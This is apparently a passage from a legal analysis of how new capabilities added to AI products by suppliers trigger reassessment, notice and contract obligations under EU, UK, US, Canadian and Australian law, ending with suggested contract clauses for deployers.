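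A company still has to notice when an update brings a product under the new law, which covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An assistant that formats application forms probably doesn't do this. If an update lets it rank the applicants and the hiring manager interviews only the top five, it probably does. The company would then have to meet the law's notice and record requirements.

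Colorado's older consumer privacy law, the Colorado Privacy Act, remains in force and still requires reassessment. Under its rules, a business must update its data protection assessment when a modification materially changes the level of risk. The rules' examples include changes to the algorithm and to the processing software, and a supplier's update easily fits these examples. For profiling that has legal or similarly significant effects, the business must also review the assessment at least once a year. These rules protect consumers but not employees or job applicants, so they would apply to a website that profiles prospective tenants but not to the retailer's recruiting tool.

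### Scheduled reviews

A review every year or every three years can catch an update that nobody noticed when it arrived, because the reviewer compares the product with the last assessment. This helps when a supplier's change logs are incomplete, but only if the reviewer examines the product afresh instead of confirming the earlier text.

X's annual reports show that a regular review can miss a function altogether. In a case against Meta, the company did identify the risk. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticised Meta's assessment of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated material to impersonate public figures. The Commission considered that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports and that Meta had failed to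 learn from experience. The finding is preliminary and Meta can still contest it. If the Commission confirms it, Meta's four annual reviews will have done little to reduce a known risk.

### Rules for Canadian and US government bodies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a standard questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. It must also publish the result. It must then review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

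The Canadian requirement applies regardless of who made the change, so a vendor's update counts. The directive sets no number of days for the new assessment, but the result can force a department to change its process. Suppose a system that checks whether benefit applications are complete gains the ability to judge photographs of an applicant's home. The department's answers to the questionnaire change, and the new score may move the system from level II to level III. At level III, a human must make the final decision, so a department that had automated the whole process would have to put officials back into it or turn the new function off.

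Under the Canadian directive, using an existing system for another programme would change its scope and require a new assessment, even if the software stayed the same. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, leaves it uncertain whether wider use of an unchanged system is a substantial modification.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 governs how federal agencies use AI. Its stricter requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The agency should then update the assessment periodically, on a schedule it sets.

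The memorandum relies on monitoring, rather than a deadline, to prompt agencies to reassess a system after a supplier's update. Agencies should design this monitoring to detect changes to a system after deployment and changes in its data or context of use. This could work better than a fixed deadline if the agency runs the same tests every week, but an agency with weak monitoring may not discover that it has anything to reassess. The previous memorandum, M-24-10 of 2024, required a human review with new testing at least once a year and after significant modifications. Removing that firmer rule for updates leaves more to each agency's judgement.

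A new function can also make a federal AI system high-impact. An agency might use a general assistant to summarise letters from veterans, with officials still reading the letters before making a decision. If the assistant starts to recommend who should receive a disability payment, and officials generally follow its recommendations, its output becomes a principal basis for the decision. The agency then has to meet the stricter requirements for high-impact AI or stop using the assistant in that way.

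### How each rule treats a supplier's update

The wording of the trigger for a new assessment often matters more than the deadline. Some duties apply before an organisation "makes" or "deploys" something, which fits its own decisions. Others apply when a product, an activity or a risk changes, so they also cover what a supplier does. Article 35(11) of the GDPR is one of these, because it refers to a change in the risk. For a deployer subject to several of these rules, the simplest policy is to assess before any change it knows about in advance, and to count California's 45 days from the date of any unannounced change.

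| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must act | Does a supplier's update count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, change duty | Significant change to the service's design or operation | Before the change | Provider of the online service | Doubtful if the provider had no notice |
| UK Online Safety Act, updating duty | Assessment no longer current | No fixed number of days; Ofcom expects a yearly review | Provider of the online service | Yes |
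| EU Digital Services Act | Function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Before deployment, plus a yearly assessment | Very large platform | Yes if the platform deploys it knowingly; otherwise at the yearly assessment |
| California privacy regulations | Material change relating to an assessed activity | As soon as feasible and within 45 days, plus a review every three years | Business responsible for the data | Yes |
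| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Modification that materially changes the risk | No fixed number of days; yearly for significant profiling | Business responsible for the data | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | No impact assessment required | None | Nobody | No, but an update can bring a product within the law |
| Canada's directive | Change in functionality or scope | No fixed number of days, plus scheduled reviews | Federal department | Yes |
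| US memorandum M-25-21 | Periodic update for high-impact AI | The agency's own schedule | Federal agency | Only if monitoring or a scheduled review finds it |

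## What must users and workers be told about a new capability?

An organisation must tell people about a new AI capability when the capability changes something they have a legal right to know. EU law has separate rules for people who deal with an AI system or see its output, people whose data it processes, and workers. Consumer law protects people who buy a product that later changes. None of these rules requires a notice for every new function, but a single function can require notices under several of them.

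In the earlier example, HR told staff in the spring that the assistant saw only what they pasted into it. By the autumn, mailbox search had made that statement false. If HR had written that the assistant "answers questions and summarises documents", the statement would still have been true, but incomplete. The false statement is more urgent to correct, since an employee may keep a sensitive message in her mailbox because she believes the assistant can't reach it.

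The note also went only to staff, but the assistant can now search emails from customers and job applicants. The company therefore has to check both the note's contents and who needs to be told.

### People who use or meet the system

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides its duties between providers and deployers:

| Duty | Who must act | A new function that could trigger it |
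|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | Writing to customers |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Generating images |
| Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use | Deployer | Analysing callers' voices |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Making videos with realistic people |
| Disclose that AI produced a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Publishing without human review |

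Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups, such as age bands, by their faces or voices. Generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026), so all five duties now apply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

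The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 in July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

The Article 50 duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI does not extend to telling them what the system can do. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI system still complies after it gains memory. The European Commission treats the information people must receive about their data as a separate matter. Article 50 would therefore not have required HR to correct its note about the mailbox.

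The company's assistant may not have needed an AI notice in the spring. The Act makes an exception where the AI is obvious, and the Commission's examples include an internal assistant for staff who have proper training and know that they are using AI. The exception is narrow, since there must be "almost no doubt" that the system is AI. A helpdesk chatbot open to customers doesn't qualify, and the company that built it, as its provider, must make sure that customers know they are using AI.

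It is not enough to tell users that a chatbot is AI only in the terms and conditions, to call it an "assistant", or to post a general banner saying that services on the website use AI. If the company then gives the chatbot a telephone line, callers won't see the label on the chat window. The Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of the call, and doesn't consider a distinctive tone sufficient by itself.

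### Agents that write to outsiders

Suppose the staff assistant drafts replies to suppliers, and an employee reads each one and sends it. The supplier is dealing with the employee, so the duty to disclose an AI interaction doesn't apply. In the summer the assistant becomes an agent and starts answering routine queries by itself. The duty now applies because the supplier is dealing directly with AI and isn't covered by the exception for trained staff. It still applies if an employee can step in but doesn't properly review the messages and send them herself.

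Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A label at the top of an email, for example, could disclose that the sender is artificial. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will interact with, so they must design it to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. It should also identify itself to the person instructing it at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. This applies even when it relies on other agents' output.

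According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the wording on agents is among the main additions to the May draft. The requirement to disclose the person behind an agent goes further than the Act, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could contest that requirement in court, though a supplier who receives an offer from an agent needs to know whose offer it is.

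The provider is legally responsible for the AI label, but the deployer can make it less effective. If an administrator instructs the agent to sign every message "Anna, Purchasing", recipients may overlook or disbelieve the label. Before letting an agent contact outsiders, the deployer should have it send a few messages to the deployer's own external accounts and read them as a recipient would.

### What voice and images add

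The deepfake duty covers images, audio and video but not text, so a deployer can become subject to it because its supplier adds a new medium. For example, the company's communications team uses the assistant to draft the chief executive's annual message to staff. This year the assistant can also make videos, and the team produces one in which a realistic avatar of the chief executive thanks everyone for their work. The Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a deepfake. The video counts as one even though she approved the script and nobody meant to deceive anyone.

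The company has to label the video in a way staff can see or hear without special software. It can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark. The label must appear by the time each person first sees the video, so a label at the beginning isn't enough if people are likely to join partway through.

A video with an invented presenter may need a label too. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and mentions realistic AI-generated avatars as an example. That is a broad reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it is correct. Labelling a training video is easy, so few employers would have reason to challenge the Commission's reading in court.

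Product pictures are harder for a marketing team to classify. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated mountain is normally not a deepfake, but an AI-generated picture that makes the car look better than it is can be. A team that used the assistant only for captions never had to make this distinction.

Adding voice analysis to a tool can trigger the duty to disclose emotion recognition. If a call centre's text tool starts to detect anger in customers' voices, the centre must tell customers that emotion recognition is in use, even if the software analyses recordings after the calls. Article 50 doesn't require the centre to explain why it uses emotion recognition, but data protection law does. The Act bans analysing employees in the same way, even if the centre notifies them.

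A change in how people work with the assistant can trigger the duty to disclose AI's role in published text. A company needn't disclose AI's role in a sustainability report if competent staff properly review it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Suppose the assistant then gains access to the company's website and rewrites a section after staff sign off. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) notes that the exception no longer applies once AI modifies the text after sign-off. The company then has to review the new wording or disclose that AI produced it.

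Several of these duties can apply to one product. DLA Piper describes a financial firm whose website customers can talk to an AI adviser, an avatar with a synthetic voice and appearance. The avatar analyses their faces and voices for stress, and it publishes market commentary without proper human review. It therefore involves the duties on AI disclosure, marking, emotion recognition and public-interest text, some of which may fall to the vendor and some to the firm. If the avatar had begun as a text chatbot and gained these functions one at a time, the firm would have had to check the whole list of duties each time.

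### People whose data the system processes

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people, among other things, why it uses their data, who receives the data, how long it keeps the data and whether it sends any outside the EU. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets from elsewhere. Changes that make a data protection impact assessment out of date, such as longer retention or a new model supplier, can also make these details wrong.

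A privacy notice doesn't always need rewording when personal data goes to a new recipient, because the GDPR allows the notice to list categories of recipients, such as "IT service providers". When Microsoft added Anthropic to Microsoft 365 Copilot, that category would probably have covered the change for a company whose data stayed in the EU, but it would not have covered a new transfer outside the EU.

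Under Articles 13(3) and 14(4) of the GDPR, the controller must inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. If a manager wants to use mailbox search to judge which team members have been uncooperative, the company has to tell the team first, though telling them doesn't make the evaluation lawful. When a supplier turns on such a function by default, the company should turn it off until it has updated the notice, just as it would if a data protection impact assessment were unfinished.

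The people mentioned in other people's emails are the hardest to reach. Article 14 normally gives a controller a month at most to inform them. It makes an exception where informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A company can't realistically write to everyone whose name appears in its mailboxes, so it would probably have to rely on a clear and current notice on its website. It can't use this exception for job applicants, because it has their addresses and is already writing to them.

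In their 2018 guidelines on transparency, EU regulators accept that most people only glance at messages about changes to a privacy notice. They expect the controller to announce important changes in a way that most recipients will notice, such as an email or a pop-up. They consider it insufficient and unfair to tell people to check the notice regularly for changes. Important changes always include a new purpose but exclude spelling corrections.

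### Workers

Before using a high-risk system at work, employers will also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. This duty, in Article 26(7) of the AI Act, applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to inform people, including job applicants, when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

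Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers before use but has no provision for later updates. If a system that already allocates shifts by individual performance starts to use more data, the article doesn't clearly require a second notice, though the GDPR may. The duty is clearer when an update brings a product into the high-risk tier. A scheduling tool that only matched shifts to contracts would normally be outside that tier. If its vendor starts selling it to allocate tasks according to each worker's behaviour, the employer has to inform the workers before using it that way.

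National law in some countries gives workers much more than information. In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical equipment intended to monitor their behaviour or performance. The courts have long interpreted "intended" to cover any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Section 90 also requires the employer to inform the council in good time of the employer's plans to use AI.

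This test depends on what a system can do, so it fits new functions unusually well. For example, administrators can search and export the memories that Microsoft Copilot stores about its users' work. An employer that never intends to look at these memories would still have trouble arguing that the function can't be used for monitoring.

A January 2024 decision of the Hamburg Labour Court shows a limit of this right. A works council asked the court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts. The court refused because the employer had no access to the accounts and couldn't see who used ChatGPT, when or for what, and because an existing agreement already covered the browser. The legal analysis would probably differ if the employer bought a company licence with activity logs for administrators, even though employees would type the same questions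 into the same chatbot.

Negotiation takes time, and suppliers often give only two weeks' notice before a function turns on automatically. A sensible works agreement would therefore list the functions the council has approved and require any others to stay off until the council has considered them.

### Consumers

Consumer law is relevant when a deployer sells a service that contains AI, or when a supplier changes a product that people already pay for. In the EU, traders must describe a service's main characteristics before a consumer signs up, and the European Commission considers that an AI function may be one of them. The best-known disputes about changes made after sign-up come from the United States and Australia.

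In February 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start sharing customers' data or using it to train AI, and to disclose this only by quietly and retroactively amending a privacy policy. The staff cited earlier cases, including one against Vitagene, a genetic testing company that the FTC accused of widening its data sharing without properly telling customers who had already given it their data.

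The warning in the FTC's post was never binding, but it rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which still prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the FTC had removed several other AI posts of that period from its website, so a compliance policy would do better to cite the statute and the cases. The warning concerns only looser use of data that people gave under earlier promises, so it would not apply to a new function that keeps those promises.

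The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 after it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 plans for households. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft announced the changes in a blog post and two emails to subscribers. The ACCC alleges that these messages gave about 2.7 million people the impression that they had to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel.

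Subscribers could also move to a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, but Microsoft's emails didn't mention it. Subscribers could find the plan only by starting to cancel. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed it and wants penalties and redress for customers.

*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that neither the emails nor the October 2024 blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who wanted to leave. It also says that the emails told people how to manage their subscriptions, and that a support article and another blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

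Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments, for convincing reasons. Microsoft's message about subscribers' choices left out the cheapest one, and the fact that subscribers expect software to change doesn't explain the omission. As of 20 July 2026, Microsoft had filed its defence but the court had not given judgment. The UK's competition authority has since opened its own investigation into whether Microsoft obscured the Classic plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

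The Australian case doesn't cover business subscriptions, so employers can't expect redress from it. But it does suggest that any organisation announcing a new function should tell its customers about any option to refuse it or keep the old price.

In *Thele v. Google*, a class action filed in a federal court in California in November 2025, a Gmail user alleges that Google switched Gemini on in October for Gmail, Chat and Meet users, who had previously had to opt in. The plaintiff argues that this gave Google access to private communications without consent, in breach of California's Invasion of Privacy Act. These allegations remain unproved. Responding to similar claims in the press in November, Google denied changing anyone's settings and said that it didn't use Gmail content to train Gemini. The statement about training doesn't address the claim that Gemini had access to users' messages.

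### Notices that nobody reads

One could object that these notices are wasted effort because people don't read them. The evidence for this is good, at least for long documents. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Given the chance to skip the privacy policy, 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with employers and required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

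The Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop noticing them. Under the guidelines, one prominent AI notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. Repeated reminders are for riskier situations, such as health advice, companion chatbots and agents whose actions the user needs to control.

But the students were skipping long contracts to get to a new website, which is different from reading one sentence about a change to something they already use. In a small field study by Almuhimedi and colleagues (2015), *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, 23 people received phone alerts about how often particular apps had collected their data. Almost all of them reviewed their settings in response, and more than half restricted some apps further. The study was far too small to predict how a whole workforce would react, but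 it suggests that people pay attention when a notice is specific, concerns them and gives them something to do.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose announcing only changes that affect how far users should rely on a system. An employer could adapt this by notifying staff individually when an assistant can see, keep or send something new, and listing smaller changes on a page that people can consult. For the mailbox function, the message might read: "From Monday, the assistant can search your mailbox if you ask it to. You can turn this off in Settings." This message would work best on the screen where an employee first uses the function. Customers and applicants never see that screen, so the company still has to update the notice they receive.

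## What must a supplier tell its customers, and what can a contract add?

The EU's AI Act places no general duty on suppliers to warn ordinary business customers before adding a function to an AI product. It requires model developers to keep documentation for companies that build on their models, and will require high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. Data protection law adds a duty to announce new subprocessors. For most other changes, a deployer learns only what its contract entitles it to know or what the supplier chooses to publish.

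A deployer can't reassess a change it doesn't know about, but a legal deadline may already be running. California's 45 days, for example, run from the date of the change, so a deployer can miss the deadline because its supplier didn't tell it about the change.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up information about the model, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

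- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and infrastructure a company needs to integrate the model
- information about the training data.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

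Some new capabilities make this documentation wrong. If a text model starts to accept images, for example, its provider has to correct the entry on modalities. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a new version of a model requires an update to the existing documentation, while a distinct new model needs its own. But memory and mailbox search usually belong to the system around the model, so a provider could add both without changing the model's documentation.

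The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep comprehensive, current documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also publish a contact for companies that want more information, and normally have to answer within 14 days. This helps a company that knows what to ask, but Article 53 sets no notice period for changes, and a provider can arguably make current information available by updating a web page.

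### Why most deployers have no right to it

"Downstream providers" have a right to this information. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The company in the earlier example is a downstream provider of its helpdesk chatbot, so it can ask the model's developer for the Annex XII information. It is only a deployer of the staff assistant, which can search its mailboxes, so it has no such right for that product.

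The definition also covers a supplier that builds an assistant on its own model. The documentation may then pass only between the supplier's own teams, and the Act doesn't require the supplier to show it to the customer.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article on how the Act divides duties, draws on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. All four favour making the supplier announce a new function, because the supplier decides to add it, knows the launch date, hopes to profit from it and has the means to contact its customers.

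Deployers of high-risk systems will get more information under Article 13, which applies to Annex III systems from December 2027. The provider must supply instructions for use that describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, any changes the provider determined in advance at the first conformity assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. An employer that buys a recruiting tool in 2028 should therefore be able to read which updates its vendor has already planned.

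Article 13 doesn't specify how long before an unplanned update the employer must receive new instructions. Article 20 requires a provider to inform deployers, where applicable, when it corrects, disables or withdraws a high-risk system because the system doesn't comply with the Act. A new function that works as intended wouldn't trigger that duty.

### Written agreements further up the chain

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of supplies the rule covers and made breaches punishable by fines. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

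The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that contracts now need to allocate responsibility for model updates, change management, testing and audit rights, among other things. It gives the example of an insurance claims tool, customised by an integrator, that runs on another company's model. Someone must be able to explain the model, control its updates and support the conformity assessment, and each of these tasks may fall to a different company.

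An employer that uses a recruiting tool isn't a party to the agreements Article 25(4) requires. It benefits from them only if the vendor learns about a change and tells the employer.

The vendor may not learn about it either. Suppose the vendor builds its tool on a general assistant from a second company, which licenses the underlying model from a third. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways for information to reach the vendor. In a bilateral arrangement, the vendor makes separate agreements with the assistant's supplier and the model's developer. In a sequential one, the vendor deals only with the assistant's supplier, which gets what it needs from the developer.

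The wording of Article 25(4) points towards bilateral agreements, but Schnurr prefers the sequential arrangement because it follows existing contracts. The vendor may not know who developed the model, and the developer may not know that a recruiting tool uses it. Agents make this harder because they can call an outside web service that nobody had identified before the task began, so the service's operator would have had no chance to sign an agreement.

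Schnurr's preference is realistic, but a chain of contracts works only if every company in it asks for the right information. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further upstream. If the assistant's supplier didn't negotiate for notice of model changes, neither the vendor nor the employer will receive it. Schnurr also wants the duty to apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. A search engine provider would then not have to help with compliance for every recruiting tool that calls its service, but some model developers would also have no direct duty to the vendor. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow duty.

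CERRE (2025) points out that cloud platforms hosting many models could also be pivotal for sharing information about risks, but that the Act "barely contemplates" them.

### No rule on announcing modifications

CERRE found the Act "largely silent" on how companies should notify each other about modifications to AI systems. It asks the Commission to clarify who must notify whom, including between providers and deployers. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) repeats the request for clear rules.

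When EU lawmakers amended Article 25 in July 2026, they spelled out the help that an original provider owes to a company that takes over as provider, but they didn't add a duty to announce modifications. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 90*, the Commission could recommend voluntary contract terms for providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers, which might fill part of the gap.

Borrowing from earlier work on AI supply chains, Schnurr distinguishes "push", where the supplier sends information without being asked, from "pull", where the customer requests it. He recommends push for updates, because a customer may not know there is anything to ask about. Pull suits questions that depend on the customer's own use, such as whether an update affects the accuracy of shortlists for warehouse jobs.

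Downstream providers must seek out almost everything the Act entitles them to receive. Schnurr warns that sending information unprompted requires a supplier to maintain a communication channel to every customer concerned. This could be a burden for the operator of a free web service, but hardly for a company that already bills each customer monthly.

### Notice of new subprocessors

The GDPR does require suppliers to volunteer information, but only about who handles personal data. Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If the controller has given a general authorisation, as business customers of large cloud suppliers usually do, the processor must tell it about any planned addition or replacement and give it the opportunity to object. The GDPR doesn't specify how many days' notice the processor must give. EU regulators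 expect the processor to actively alert the controller to the change, so a list on a web page that customers have to keep checking isn't enough.

This is why Microsoft's customers could expect notice when Anthropic became a subprocessor for Copilot. The same rule would not have required notice of Copilot's memory if Microsoft and its existing subprocessors handled all the data. A supplier may therefore have to give formal notice of a new company that stores backups but not of a new function that summarises every employee's email.

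The right to object is also weaker than it sounds. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens after an objection, and a supplier that runs one service for all its customers is unlikely to drop a subprocessor because one customer objects. Contracts commonly let the customer end the affected service instead, but a company whose staff depend on that service every day will seldom do so over one subprocessor.

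Other parts of Article 28 are more useful for new functions, and they protect any deployer whose supplier is its processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and must help with the controller's data protection impact assessment, taking into account the information it has. A data protection officer who hears about a memory function can therefore ask the supplier in writing what the function stores, where and for how long.

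Article 28 also requires the contract to describe the nature and purpose of the processing and the types of personal data involved. If the contract describes the service as "answering questions about text that users submit", the customer can argue that searching mailboxes goes beyond its instructions. That argument is much harder to make if the contract refers only to "providing and improving the service", the broader wording that suppliers' lawyers prefer.

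### What US agencies should ask for

US government purchasing rules directly address new features. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, available in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends on or after that date.

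Under the memorandum, agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring vendors to notify them before integrating "new AI enhancements, features, or components". This wording describes the deployer's problem well but requires little, because an agency can consider such a clause and decide against it, and the memorandum suggests no notice period. Agencies should also ensure, before a feature's release, that it will meet the separate rules on federal use of AI, which they can do only if they know the feature is coming.

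The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one fails them. A rollback clause is a good remedy for a model that starts making more mistakes, but it does little about an unwanted function that works correctly. For example, an assistant that gains access to case files might still pass every accuracy test in the contract, so the clause would not be triggered.

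The rules on testing are firmer. Contracts must allow the agency to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, which should resemble the data in actual use and be inaccessible to the vendor. Vendors must provide the access and time for this. Such tests could reveal an unannounced change if the agency also tests for capabilities the product was not supposed to have.

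The memorandum's biggest gap is that it excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI built into it, such as a word processor or map navigation. Agencies have to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The memorandum would probably cover word processing software used mainly for its AI, but not ordinary software that suggests text or corrects spelling.

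This exclusion makes sense for a spelling checker, but office software is also one of the main routes by which new AI functions reach existing customers. Google's office suite still has the many non-AI uses it had before Google added Gemini. An agency could reasonably classify such a suite as a common commercial product and never negotiate a clause on new features, even though its assistant can now read an inbox. The memorandum doesn't explain when added AI functions bring a previously excluded product into scope.

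The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, also sets clauses for its own contracts. Agencies that buy through GSA need to check those clauses as well as the memorandum. M-25-22 required GSA to create an online repository for purchasing AI, which may include standard contract language, but only executive branch agencies can use it, so private companies will have to find ready-made clauses elsewhere.

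### What standard terms promise

Suppliers' standard terms generally protect customers better against lost functions than against new ones. In 2025, Microsoft promised in its online services terms to give 12 months' notice before removing a material feature or ending a service, with exceptions for security, legal and performance reasons. Google Cloud made a similar 12-month promise for services and important functions that it discontinued without a comparable replacement. Suppliers retire individual AI models on much shorter notice. For other material changes, Google promised to tell customers who had subscribed to such notices, so others could miss them.

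OpenAI's and Anthropic's notice provisions mainly covered changes to the contract. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 promised at least 30 days' notice of an update that OpenAI judged would materially affect the customer's rights or obligations. Under Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025, revised terms generally took effect 30 days after Anthropic posted them. A new agent can transform what a product does without altering either side's rights or obligations, so neither provision gave customers reliable warning of a new agent.

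These promises reflect what business customers used to worry about. A company whose accounts department relied on a piece of software feared that the vendor would withdraw it, and regarded extra functions as a bonus. That view of extra functions was reasonable when they added a new chart type, but it is much less reasonable when they let the software read and send email.

Suppliers revise their standard terms often and negotiate different ones with large customers. A deployer should therefore check the version it accepted, including any terms that apply only to new features, before assuming that it will or won't receive notice.

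### Model clauses for public buyers

Public bodies in the EU can start from free model clauses. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary on how to adapt them. The clauses are not binding, and the disclaimer in the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) describes them as a working document and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses them.

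The light version is arguably more valuable for a deployer of a general office assistant, because the Act gives that deployer few rights to information. The high-risk version dates from February 2025, so a buyer has to check it against the 2026 amendments to Article 25 and the new starting dates.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, warns that trustworthy AI requires much more than relying on model clauses. He is right that clauses still have to be enforced. A city that secures the right to test every new version gains very little if it employs nobody who can run the tests.

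Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses for government buyers. They address the possibility that a contractor may start using AI to do the work, which a buyer of ordinary services can easily overlook. M-25-22 similarly asks US agencies to decide when vendors must disclose this. For example, a council may never license an AI product, but a translation agency it hires could still put the council's documents into one.

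Private companies can look at SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which include provisions on a provider's own suppliers and on suspension and termination. Suspension suits new functions because a customer may want to stop using part of a service for three weeks while it completes an assessment, without ending the whole contract.

### Clauses worth asking for

Five clauses would solve most of the problems a supplier's updates cause. Each has a weaker version that a supplier is more likely to accept.

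| Clause | What to ask for | A weaker form |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | An email to a named contact 30 days before the change | An email 14 days before |
| Off by default | New functions stay off until the customer's administrator enables them | An off switch that works before launch |
| Version availability | The old version stays available for a fixed period | A return to the old version if the new one fails agreed tests |
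| Test access | The customer can try the change in a separate area before staff receive it | The supplier's own test results for that version |
| Exit | The customer can leave without penalty if a change makes the product unsuitable | The customer can leave at the next renewal and export its data |

The effect of a notice clause depends on which changes it covers. If it covers "material changes" and leaves the supplier to decide what is material, the supplier may reasonably decide that a popular new feature is not. A safer clause requires notice whenever the product will be able to read, keep, send or act on something new, or the supplier weakens a safeguard. The notice should state which data the new function uses, who receives them, how long the supplier keeps them and how to turn the function off.

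Keeping new features off by default protects a company better than notice does, because it works even when the person who receives the emails is away. The clause should also preserve the administrator's earlier choices, since a feature's release from beta has reset them before. It should exempt security fixes, because a customer that could delay every patch for 30 days would be less safe, and no sensible supplier would agree to it.

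A contract term that keeps a model version available suits API access, where the customer's software already calls a particular model. It makes little sense for a finished assistant that the supplier runs as one product for everybody, and customers of such an assistant would do better to negotiate for the ability to switch new capabilities off.

M-25-22's rule about keeping test data from the vendor is worth copying in contract terms on test access, because a vendor that has the questions can adjust the product to pass them. Schnurr's paper suggests another useful term, requiring a supplier to share information about serious incidents connected with its component, including those found in other customers' systems. A retailer could then learn that a model update had distorted another retailer's shortlists before the update affected its own.

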